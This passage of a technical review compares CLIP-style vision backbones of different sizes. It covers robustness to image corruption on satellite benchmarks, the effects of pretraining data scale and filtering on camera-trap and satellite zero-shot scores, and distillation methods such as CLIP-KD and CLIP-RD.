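| Detection | RemoteCLIP | 60.4 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 64.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Detection | GeoRSCLIP | 60.2 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 63.4 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

In scene classification, RemoteCLIP's ViT-L is slightly worse than its ViT-B on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so the larger backbone's advantage is not just higher clean accuracy. More than a third of the difference in accuracy drop between the two sizes comes from motion blur, which lowers accuracy by 33 to 39 points for the ViT-B models and 21 to 26 for the ViT-L models. Without motion blur, ViT-L's drop is still almost 2 points smaller.

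In detection, ViT-L's larger drop may only reflect its higher starting point. It scores nearly 10 points more on clean images, and all four models lose about 9 percent of their clean score. On the odds scale, though, ViT-L still loses slightly more, so the result depends on the measure. In segmentation, ViT-L loses more even as a share of its clean score, at 11 to 14 percent compared with 10 percent for ViT-B. ViT-L is still usually the better choice, since its average score on corrupted images is higher in every row of the table.

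### Noise, patches and added heads

Li and colleagues suggest that a larger backbone may amplify sensitivity to corruption in tasks that depend on pixels or regions. Their scores for individual corruptions suggest a narrower effect. The table shows how many points of mean IoU some of the corruptions cost in segmentation:

| Corruption | RemoteCLIP ViT-B | RemoteCLIP ViT-L | GeoRSCLIP ViT-B | GeoRSCLIP ViT-L |
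|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 13.7 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | 8.0 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Missing stripes | 12.5 | 5.5 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.8 | 11.6 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 3.4 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 19.8 |

ViT-L is much more robust than ViT-B to haze and changes in brightness, but much less robust to noise. Under salt-and-pepper noise, it even scores 8 to 11 points lower than ViT-B. Without the two kinds of noise, the average drop in segmentation is 5.7 points for RemoteCLIP's ViT-B and 4.7 for its ViT-L. For GeoRSCLIP, the drops are 5.7 for ViT-B and 6.0 for ViT-L. In detection, the drops for the two sizes then differ by at most 0.1 points.

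Patch size could produce this pattern. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average brightness of a patch with side p has noise of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p^2}}=\frac{\sigma}{p}.$$

The noise left in a patch's average is σ/32 for ViT-B/32 and σ/14 for ViT-L/14, or 2.3 times as much. This is only a rough guide, since a token holds more than the average of its patch. Large patches would also explain why blur barely lowers ViT-B/32's segmentation scores, since the model already made little use of fine detail. In scene classification, a model can combine evidence from the whole image, which can average out more of the noise. Noise reduces scene classification scores less for GeoRSCLIP's ViT-L than for its ViT-B, though RemoteCLIP's results are mixed. Detection fits the explanation less well, because blur lowers the scores of both sizes by about 6 to 7 points.

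Another of Li and colleagues' results counts against size as the cause. RVSA, a ViT-B trained without text to fill in hidden parts of images, loses 21 points from Gaussian noise and 25 from salt-and-pepper noise in segmentation. This is more than either ViT-L loses, so a model does not have to be large to be sensitive to noise. A CLIP-style ViT-B/16 with the same training would help separate patch size from parameter count, but REOBench does not include one.

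The networks added for each task could also contribute. Classification needs only one linear layer, while segmentation and detection use large added networks. For segmentation, Li and colleagues took features from layers 4, 6, 8 and 12, and they give no separate layer numbers for ViT-L. If they used the same layers in ViT-L, which has 24, the segmentation network received no features from the second half of the backbone. Features from earlier layers may be more sensitive to pixel noise.

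RemoteCLIP was probably trained on the clean DIOR test images, with captions based on their labels. Its training set contains 23,463 images from DIOR, which is exactly the number of training and test images combined in REOBench's version of the dataset. This does not seem to have mattered much, since GeoRSCLIP gets almost the same detection scores.

### Why robustness to corruption may not carry over to new regions

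*REOBench* and FMoW measure different kinds of robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls a shift "near" when atmospheric or sensor effects degrade images of the same scenes from the same sensors, and "far" when the images come from a different region or sensor. REOBench's corruptions are near shifts. For example, haze makes an airport harder to see but doesn't change the airport, its label or the share of airports in the test set.

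Buildings in the later years and the worst region that FMoW tests may look different from those in the training images, and some types may be more or less common. A model can ignore noise perfectly and still fail to recognize a school in a region with few training examples, while learning from schools all over the world may not prevent errors on noisy images. Training on artificially degraded images could help with noise but would not add examples of unfamiliar buildings.

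Corruption divides the odds of a correct scene label by about 4 for the two ViT-B models and by 2.2 and 3.3 for the two ViT-L models. By contrast, the shift in time on FMoW reduced the odds by nearly the same factor for all four general CLIP backbones that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned.

The difficulty of a far shift also depends on the regions involved. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of the distance between geographic datasets and found that it predicts how hard it is to transfer a model from one to another. REOBench has no comparable measure, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may not reflect the world's variety of places and sensors.

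### Other comparisons across sensors and sizes

RemoteCLIP offers some evidence on a change of sensor. Its training images are mostly sharp, while those in EuroSAT, a land-use dataset made from Sentinel-2 satellite images, are only 64 pixels wide. Liu and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on EuroSAT before and after the additional training:

| Backbone | OpenAI CLIP | RemoteCLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
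| ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 17.2 | −24.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.1 | 36.0 | −11.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 60.2 | 59.9 | −0.3 |

The larger the backbone, the less accuracy it lost on this unfamiliar kind of image. But RemoteCLIP's ViT-L/14 also trained on a ninth as many samples, so it may have kept its accuracy because it changed less. The pattern also did not hold on PatternNet, another of the study's 12 datasets, where ViT-L/14 lost 5 points and the smaller backbones lost about 1.

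Two studies compare ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16, which differ mainly in patch size. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment* (2023) trained on satellite images paired with photos taken on the ground, and ViT-B/16 scored 63.8 percent on EuroSAT compared with 47.8 for ViT-B/32. In *S-CLIP* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning on captioned satellite images reduced ViT-B/16's average lead across five datasets from 4.1 points to 0.7. Smaller patches may therefore matter more on coarse satellite images than on sharp ones, although the two studies also trained their models differently.

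Further training can also remove the advantage of a larger model. *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026) introduced OmniRSCLIP, a CLIP model for several kinds of sensor. On four zero-shot datasets, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averages 74.9 percent and its ViT-B/16 averages 70.6. The same two sizes of OmniRSCLIP average 87.9 and 88.1, respectively. These are standard scene datasets, so the result does not show that the two sizes would be equally robust to a new sensor.

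Comparing scores from different papers can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report 61.4 percent on EuroSAT for GeoRSCLIP's ViT-B/32, while *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Scene Classification* (2024) lists 59.9 percent for its ViT-L/14, which would make the larger model look worse. Within the 2024 study, however, accuracy rises to 68.3 percent with the larger ViT-H/14. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) documents 47 cases in which papers report scores at least 5 points apart for what appears to be the same model and benchmark.

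Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, avoided this problem by testing 100 models for satellite and general images under fixed settings. They found only a weak correlation between a model's compute per image and its segmentation performance. This result concerns accuracy on the benchmarks themselves, but it is another reason not to assume that a larger backbone will label pixels better.

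The gap also depends on the dataset and on whether the backbone stays frozen. *CGEarthEye* (2025) compares five sizes of a vision transformer trained on satellite images without text. With frozen backbones, accuracy on FMoW was 56.1 percent for ViT-B and 77.6 percent for ViT-L. After full training, the two were practically equal, at 88.5 and 88.7 percent. On AID, the dataset that REOBench uses for classification, even the frozen models differed by less than 2 points.

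In *FusionRS*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the most closely matched comparison of two CLIP sizes. They used an image generator to turn ordinary satellite and aerial images into infrared-style ones, then trained OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on the same 50,000 examples, with the same batch size and three random seeds each. They tested how well the models matched infrared-style images with captions among about 9,500 test examples. Mean recall, which averages how often the right match is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, was 32.8 percent for ViT-L/14 and 24.1 percent for ViT-B/32. These scores varied by less than 0.1 points across seeds.

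This comparison isolates the choice of backbone well, although the two models also differ in patch size. It does not test robustness to a new sensor, because both models had trained on infrared-style images. The tests with real thermal cameras used only ViT-B/32. Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 300,000 examples helped ViT-B/32 at least as much as switching to the larger backbone would have. Its mean recall reached 35.3 percent, higher than that of ViT-L/14 trained on 50,000 examples.

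## Whether more or better pretraining data makes up for a small backbone

Better pretraining data can partly make up for a small backbone. With strictly filtered data, a ViT-B/16 matches the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-L/14 trained on ordinary web data. It beats the larger model on camera traps but stays a few points behind on the ImageNet variants. Large backbones also gain from better data, often more than small ones, so the gap seldom closes when both train on the same image-text pairs.

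Whether pretraining data can make up for a small backbone depends largely on how the data changes. Adding more image-text pairs of the same kind, using pairs from a different source, and selecting pairs more strictly affect robustness differently.

### More pairs of the same kind

Since 2022, many researchers have held that the number of training pairs affects a CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues did not vary training set size themselves. They ruled it out as a cause of CLIP's robustness because Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on random subsets of a dataset move along the trend line without leaving it.

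Ramanujan and colleagues later tried this with CLIP. They trained a ViT-B/32 on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pairs, for the same number of steps, and tested it zero-shot on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The trend was about the same for all three pretraining sets. They suspected that a tenfold range of sizes was too narrow to reveal an effect.

Their experiments with labelled images seem to contradict this. Among networks that they pretrained on labelled photos and then fine-tuned on iWildCam, the amount of pretraining data influenced effective robustness most. Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet photos was about as good as no pretraining, 25,000 photos clearly helped, and the full 1.28 million helped more. But OpenAI's CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, lie on the same line as the networks pretrained on all of ImageNet. The benefit of more data therefore seems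 to run out far below the size of any large CLIP dataset.

### One, ten and a hundred billion pairs

Researchers covered a much wider range of dataset sizes in a study presented at CVPR 2026, training SigLIP models with three backbones on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model was trained on 100 billion samples in total, so those with the smallest dataset were trained on each pair about 100 times. Two of the backbones, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, have the same patch size, so comparing them isolates the effect of parameter count better than comparing any two of OpenAI's transformers.

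For each model and test, the researchers fitted a curve that levels off at a limit $E_\infty$, as Nezhurina and colleagues did, but with the number of samples seen, n, in place of compute:

$$E(n)=E_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

If the lowest error a small model can reach is higher than the error a large model has already reached, more training cannot make up for the small model's size.

The table shows zero-shot error rates in percent. GLDv2 contains photos of landmarks, Dollar Street contains photos of household objects from homes at different income levels, and GeoDE contains photos of everyday objects from six world regions.

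| Test | Backbone | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion | Fitted limit with 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 41.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | ViT-H/14 | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 23.3 |
| GLDv2 | ViT-B/16 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| GLDv2 | ViT-L/16 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| GLDv2 | ViT-H/14 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
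| Dollar Street | ViT-B/16 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| Dollar Street | ViT-L/16 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 46.2 |
| Dollar Street | ViT-H/14 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 44.1 |
| GeoDE | ViT-B/16 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| GeoDE | ViT-L/16 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| GeoDE | ViT-H/14 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

On ImageNet, the small backbone's error levels off higher than the larger backbones' error. Training ViT-B/16 on a hundred times as many pairs lowers its error by only 2.2 points. According to the fitted curve, ten times as many samples would bring the error to about 38.2 percent. The curve's limit is 37.9 percent, almost 7 points above the error of a ViT-L/16 trained on 1 billion pairs. The landmark test gives the same result.

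More data can make up for the size difference between the two larger backbones. ViT-L/16 trained on 100 billion pairs has an ImageNet error of 28.5 percent, slightly lower than that of ViT-H/14 trained on 1 billion. But ViT-H/14 gains the most from extra pairs, so its lead over ViT-L/16 on the same data grows from 1.6 points with 1 billion pairs to 3.6 with 100 billion.

The limits for Dollar Street and GeoDE are less reliable. On GeoDE, ViT-B/16's measured error rises as the dataset grows, while its fitted limit falls from 6.1 percent with 1 billion pairs to 5.4 percent with 100 billion. The fitted α is about 0.25, so halving the distance to the limit would take $2^{1/0.25}=16$ times as many samples, far beyond the range the researchers measured.

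GeoDE, like FMoW, allows a comparison by region. All nine models were least accurate on images from Africa. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy there from 92.0 to 93.5 percent for ViT-L/16 and from 91.5 to 93.6 percent for ViT-H/14, but lowered it from 89.4 to 88.8 percent for the smaller ViT-B/16.

### Pairs from a different source

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust almost entirely because of the diversity of its training images. They compared this explanation with four others: the size of the training set, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

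To isolate the effect of the captions, they built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 ImageNet photos with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. They trained a CLIP ResNet-50 on the photos with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same photos with class labels. The CLIP models were close to the usual trend for ImageNet models, so learning from captions had not made them more robust.

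Fang and colleagues also did the reverse, training on varied web photos without a language model. They trained an encoder on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr image-caption pairs, and then fine-tuned it with labels wherever a caption contained the name of an ImageNet class. This method performed about as well as CLIP trained on the same pairs. On this account, captions matter because they make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

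Changing the data source can thus change effective robustness even where adding more data from the same source does not, but no source is best for every distribution shift. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on image-text pairs from six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web (LAION and Conceptual Captions). Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on Reddit were the most robust on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, Shutterstock and the two web collections did much better than the other three sources. On ImageNet-V2, all six followed the same trend.

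Mixing the sources averaged their robustness instead of combining their strengths. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs, the trend lay between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same trend as using 15 million, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, also gave results on the mixture's line. Adding a source less suited to a particular shift can therefore reduce effective robustness to that shift, though the extra pairs may still raise accuracy.

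Neither study shows whether small backbones need different data from large ones. Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 throughout and mostly trained on 15 million pairs or fewer. Fang and colleagues did not vary size because they considered it settled that size does not affect CLIP's robustness. That is now less certain, because later results place OpenAI's larger transformers above the trend for LAION-trained models.

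### How DataComp and DFN choose pairs

Filtering starts from a large pool of web pairs and removes most of them. The usual method scores each pair with an existing CLIP-style model. With $f_0$ and $g_0$ for that model's image and text encoders, the filter keeps an image x with caption t if

$$\cos\big(f_0(x),\,g_0(t)\big)\ge c,$$

where c is a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer pairs whose captions fit the images better.

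DataComp is a benchmark for comparing ways to select image-caption pairs for pretraining. It provides CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs, and fixes the model and training recipe at each scale so that only the choice of pairs differs. Its best selection, DataComp-1B, keeps a pair if the caption matches the image well according to a CLIP model and the image belongs to a group of similar images close to an ImageNet training photo.

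A data filtering network (DFN) is a small network trained on a limited set of high-quality image-text pairs specifically to score the pairs in a larger pool. Apple's *DFN2B-CLIP-ViT-B-16* is a ViT-B/16 trained on the 2 billion pairs that a DFN selected from CommonPool. Networks with low ImageNet accuracy but clean training data can select better pairs than networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

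Filtering helps only if enough image-text pairs remain. When Fang and colleagues restricted ImageNet-Captions to English text, the dataset shrank from 464,000 to 367,000 pairs, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5 to 26.5 percent.

### What filtering does for one backbone

The OpenCLIP project has run zero-shot tests of its own models and OpenAI's on 38 datasets. Ilharco Magalhães (2023) published the scores in *Add table with results in README and overall clarify it*. They include scores for four ViT-L/14 models trained on CommonPool for the same number of samples with different filters. The table gives these models' accuracy in percent. The "expected" column gives the accuracy on the variants predicted from ImageNet accuracy, using the line fitted to the 29 LAION-trained models of Cherti and colleagues.

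| Filter | ImageNet | Five variants | Expected on the variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 67.7 | 62.5 | +5.2 |
| LAION's method | 75.5 | 69.0 | 67.0 | +2.0 |
| CLIP score | 76.4 | 71.6 | 68.3 | +3.3 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 74.9 | 72.4 | +2.5 |

The strictest filter adds 7 points on both ImageNet and the variants. The line predicts a gain of about 10 points on the variants for a model of this accuracy, so the unfiltered pool gives the most robust model relative to ImageNet accuracy. One reason may be that DataComp-1B favours images that resemble ImageNet photos, which should help most on ImageNet. These are single training runs, but the unfiltered model is further above the line than the typical scatter of the LAION-trained models, which is about two points.

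Filtering helps more at a smaller scale. A ViT-B/16 trained for about 1 billion samples reaches 45.9 percent on ImageNet without filtering and 63.1 percent with DataComp's selection, a gain of 17 points. At this scale, DataComp uses a smaller pool, a shorter training run and a smaller backbone. Any of the three could account for the larger gain, so the result does not show that small backbones benefit more from clean data.

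### Small backbones with better data against large ones

A small backbone pretrained on better data can match a large one's ImageNet accuracy. Comparing such pairs of models under distribution shift shows whether the small one is still as accurate.

| Backbone | Training data | ImageNet | Five variants | Difference from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 at 256 pixels | DataComp-1B | 72.8 | 61.2 | −2.0 |
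| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.8 | 63.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 72.3 | 67.7 | +5.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 76.2 | 65.0 | −3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3 | 67.5 | +0.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 75.5 | 71.4 | +4.3 |

The small backbones do slightly worse on the variants than their ImageNet accuracy suggests. ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B is a point more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B but 2.6 points less accurate on the variants. It is slightly ahead on ImageNet-V2 and behind on the other four, including by 4 points on ImageNet-R and 6 on ImageNet-A.

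The data could explain this shortfall, since both small models' datasets were built with filters that draw on ImageNet. Comparing models trained on the same data avoids this problem. After training on about 13 billion samples from DataComp-1B, ViT-B/32 is 1.9 points below the line, while ViT-B/16 is 0.2 points above it and ViT-L/14 is 2.5 above. More training does not bring ViT-B/32 closer to the line. After 34 billion samples at a slightly higher resolution, it comes within a point of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet (72.8 against 73.5 percent) but remains 3 points behind on the variants.

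Among models trained on LAION's data, larger backbones have almost no advantage over smaller ones at equal ImageNet accuracy. With DataComp's or OpenAI's data, the advantage is about 2 points for each step in size. Most of the gap between small and large backbones still comes from differences in general accuracy, and better data can make up that part of the gap.

### Zero-shot scores on camera traps and satellite images

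Ilharco Magalhães also reports results on iWildCam and FMoW but doesn't name the measures used. The iWildCam scores of four OpenAI models match the macro F1 on new cameras that Yuan and colleagues reported. The FMoW scores are probably worst-region accuracy, because they are lower than the average accuracies in the same study. CLIP's ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 15.7 percent on later satellite images but scores exactly 0 in Ilharco Magalhães's results. Some strong models also score 0. These zeros may come from a region with very few images, so they may be a poor measure of the model.

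Each cell below gives the iWildCam score first and the FMoW score second. The two DFN scores come from Apple's model cards. The ViT-H/14 score is for *DFN5B-CLIP-ViT-H-14*, which was trained on 5 billion pairs instead of 2 billion. A dash marks a combination missing from these results.

| Backbone | LAION-400M | OpenAI | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 7.5 / 13.0 | 7.3 / 16.8 | 9.3 / 14.8 | 8.6 / 0.0 | – |
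| ViT-B/16 | 10.3 / 15.5 | 11.0 / 18.9 | 12.2 / 12.1 | 11.8 / 15.0 | 15.6 / 14.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.5 / 17.1 | 12.1 / 22.3 | 12.6 / 20.1 | 16.1 / 24.0 | – |
| ViT-H/14 | – | – | 15.3 / 22.6 | – | 20.6 / 20.7 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | – | – | 17.6 / 23.5 | – | – |

On iWildCam, larger backbones score higher with every pretraining dataset, but the gain from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 ranges from 0.4 points with LAION-2B to 4.3 with DataComp-1B. The LAION-400M runs give a rough estimate of noise: checkpoints saved one training pass apart differ by up to 0.4 points on iWildCam and 0.6 on FMoW. The gain with LAION-2B could therefore be chance.

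More image-text pairs of the same kind help little. Pretraining on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, and for longer, improves ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 by about 2 points on iWildCam but doesn't improve ViT-L/14. On FMoW, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 improve by 2 to 3 points, while ViT-B/16 gets 3 points worse.

On camera traps, filtering the pretraining data can make up for a large difference in backbone size. ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scores 15.6, 3 points above ViT-L/14 and level with ViT-H/14, both trained on LAION-2B. Similarly, the same DFN model matched OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on CounterAnimal. But on satellite images it scores 14.1, below OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and every ViT-L/14 in the table. DFN's filtering seems to suit animal photos better than satellite images.

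Among the four CommonPool models with ViT-L/14, filtering also helps more consistently on camera traps (iWildCam) than on satellite images (FMoW). The model trained without a filter scores 12.3 on iWildCam and 19.5 on FMoW. Filtering with LAION's method raises these scores to 14.2 and 23.4, and training on DataComp-1B raises them to 16.1 and 24.0. Filtering by CLIP score raises the iWildCam score to 14.4 but lowers the FMoW score to 17.1.

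Input resolution may matter about as much as the dataset. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 12.1 on iWildCam at 224 pixels and 14.9 in its 336-pixel version, which had an extra pass of training. This 2.8-point gain is close to the difference between pretraining the same backbone on LAION-2B and on DataComp-1B.

Training only a linear classifier on OpenAI's frozen ViT-B/16 gave a macro F1 of 31.1 on the new cameras, 10 points higher than the best zero-shot model in the table.

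### Are the species simply too rare?

A natural explanation for the low scores is that web captions seldom mention ocelots or peccaries. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts occur in the pretraining datasets of CLIP and similar models. Zero-shot performance on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

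$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency}).$$

Each equal gain in performance therefore requires multiplying the number of examples by a constant factor, such as ten. This could explain why wildlife scores are low and why adding more web pairs raises them slowly. The two smaller backbones score about 2 points higher with LAION-2B than with LAION-400M, which fits this pattern, but ViT-L/14 doesn't improve at all. However, average scores on one benchmark are a crude test of a relationship at the level of individual concepts.

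How often a species appears in the pretraining data cannot alone explain the gap between backbones. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 were trained on the same captions, so every species was equally common for both, yet ViT-L/14 scores 12.1 on iWildCam and ViT-B/32 scores 7.3. Rarity could still contribute to the gap if larger models learn more from the same few examples.

The models trained on up to 100 billion pairs give some support to that idea. On average over languages with little text on the web, ViT-B/16 failed to match images with captions in 91.2 percent of cases after training on 1 billion pairs, and ViT-H/14 failed in 86.6 percent. With 100 billion pairs, the error rates were 83.2 and 70.9 percent. More data let the small model overtake a large model that had seen far fewer examples of these languages, but the large model improved twice as much when it got the same data. (The task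 depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so the size of the image backbone may not be the whole reason.)

Rare names and unfamiliar images are also different problems. The linear classifiers on frozen backbones showed that the image vectors hold much of the information needed to tell the species apart, even where classifying by class name fails to use it.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) propose the "alignment hypothesis", that a fine-tuned model does well on a new domain only where the pretrained model already gives images and their class names similar vectors. The model must have learned similar images well during pretraining, not just seen them. All the fine-tuning methods they tested performed poorly on images with low alignment.

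Results on camera-trap images fit the hypothesis in one respect, because zero-shot scores are low and even fine-tuned models remain far from perfect. But alignment does not predict the difference between backbones on these images. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 score only about a point apart zero-shot on iWildCam, while linear classifiers on their frozen vectors score 7.6 points apart. The larger backbone's vectors seem to contain more information about the animals than zero-shot classification with class names can use.

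Ramanujan and colleagues tested more directly whether pretraining on animals makes a model robust to new cameras. They pretrained networks on either the animal classes of ImageNet or its inanimate objects, with about 600,000 photos each, and fine-tuned them on iWildCam. Pretraining on animals gave slightly higher scores but about the same effective robustness. Pretraining on wildlife photos from iNaturalist, labelled with more than 5,000 species, was no better for robustness than pretraining on the same number of ImageNet photos. The networks were ordinary classifiers, not CLIP models, but the results make it unlikely that a shortage of animals in the pretraining data explains much of the drop in performance from old cameras to new ones.

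### Rich pretraining data and fine-tuning

Pretraining on a large and varied dataset does not guarantee that a model stays robust after fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB*, fine-tuned pretrained models on one ImageNet-related dataset, such as sketches, and tested them on the others. Models pretrained on large, diverse datasets began with the highest accuracy on the other datasets but lost the most. Those pretrained on LAION-2B could end up less robust than models pretrained on much smaller datasets.

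This test is severe because it fine-tunes a model on sketches alone and then evaluates it on other styles, whereas a camera-trap project trains on photos much like those it will classify later. The fine-tuning settings also matter, since a learning rate that suits one pretrained model can destroy useful features in another. Still, the result agrees with the experiments of Cherti and colleagues, in which fine-tuning reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R far more for a ViT-B/32 than for a ViT-H/14 pretrained on the same rich data.

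It is unclear whether the DFN model would keep its zero-shot advantage on camera-trap images after fine-tuning, because the main comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned backbones on iWildCam used OpenAI's models. If fine-tuned models pretrained on filtered data follow the same line relating performance at old and new sites as the CLIP models that Ramanujan and colleagues tested, a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B might recognise more animals at new sites than OpenAI's version, but mainly because it would recognise more at the old sites too.

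## Whether a small model can inherit robustness from a large one

In distillation, a large trained model (the teacher) supplies training targets for a smaller one (the student). A small CLIP model that learns from a teacher as well as from captions becomes much more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images, but most of its gain under shift is what its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict.

### What a teacher adds to a caption

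Ordinary CLIP training treats one caption in the batch as correct for an image and all the others as equally wrong. For a photo of an ocelot, "a jaguar at night" is as wrong as "a red bicycle". A teacher model gives the captions graded similarity scores, so the student can learn that the jaguar caption fits the photo better than the bicycle caption does.

Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the teacher gives to caption j for image i, and $q_{ij}$ for the student's. Both come from the same softmax over similarities as in the CLIP loss. The image-to-text half of the distillation loss is

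$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

and the other half does the same from captions to images. If the teacher gave probability 1 to each image's own caption, this would be the ordinary CLIP loss.

The temperature determines how much of the grading remains. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a factor capped at 100, and at that cap near misses get almost no probability. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) got the best results from their two teachers with factors of 60 and 70, which give near misses more probability.

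A teacher also makes heavy cropping useful. If a crop cuts out the ocelot, the caption no longer fits, but the teacher can still compare the cropped image with every caption. Faghri and colleagues found that strong image alterations lowered ImageNet accuracy from 54.9 to 51.1 percent in small training runs without a teacher. *MobileCLIP* (Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar alterations raised accuracy from 54.5 to 59.3 percent with a teacher.

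Many of these methods also train on captions written by another model. Faghri and colleagues separated the effect of these synthetic captions from that of the teacher models by training a ViT-B/16 on 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp. Its ImageNet accuracy was 44.6 percent with web captions alone, 51.9 percent with synthetic captions added, 56.3 percent with teachers instead of synthetic captions, and 61.6 percent with both.

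The loss trains the student to reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well as what it gets right. If the teacher associates polar bears with ice, training on its similarities will push the student toward the same association.

### CLIP-KD and CLIP-RD

*CLIP-KD* (2023) compares several kinds of distillation loss for CLIP. The resulting method adds three terms to the ordinary CLIP loss. The first is the loss above. The second penalises the squared distance between the student's vectors and the teacher's. The third trains the student's image vectors to match the teacher's caption vectors, and the student's caption vectors to match the teacher's image vectors.

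Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-RD*, argue that matching similarities leaves the student too much freedom. If R rotates all of the student's vectors together, then

$$(Rv)^{\top}(Rs)=v^{\top}R^{\top}Rs=v^{\top}s,$$

so every similarity between an image vector v and a text vector s stays the same, although the student's vectors may now point in quite different directions from the teacher's. CLIP-RD adds terms that compare student vectors with teacher vectors across the whole batch. The argument is weaker than it looks, because CLIP-KD's distance term already penalises such a rotation. The gains over CLIP-KD are accordingly modest.

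The main experiment uses a ViT-L/14 teacher with 304 million image-encoder parameters, trained on LAION-400M, and a ViT-B/16 student with 86 million. The student trains on only about 9.4 million pairs. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent. Its last row is an ordinary ViT-B/16 that Chung and colleagues used as a teacher elsewhere in the study.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
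|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 teacher | 72.8 | 65.5 | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| ViT-B/16, no teacher | 35.5 | 31.1 | 46.8 | 24.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP-KD | 55.4 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 43.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP-RD | 57.2 | 49.4 | 71.8 | 44.8 |
| ViT-B/16, no teacher, LAION-400M | 67.1 | 59.6 | 77.9 | 52.4 |

CLIP-RD beats CLIP-KD by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the three variants and by 1.8 on ImageNet. CLIP-RD also had higher ImageNet accuracy than CLIP-KD for all ten teacher-student pairs that Chung and colleagues tried, so the advantage is probably real.

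Distillation on a small dataset gives the CLIP-RD student a good deal of what its teacher learned, but the student remains 13 to 16 points behind on the variants. Size explains less than half of this gap on average, since a ViT-B/16, which is the same size as the student, scores 6 to 10 points higher when trained directly on the teacher's 400 million pairs.

Much smaller students fall further behind. With that LAION-trained ViT-B/16 as the teacher, a ResNet-50 student scored 10 to 12 points below it on the variants, and a ViT-T/16 with 5.6 million image-encoder parameters scored 23 to 30 points below it.

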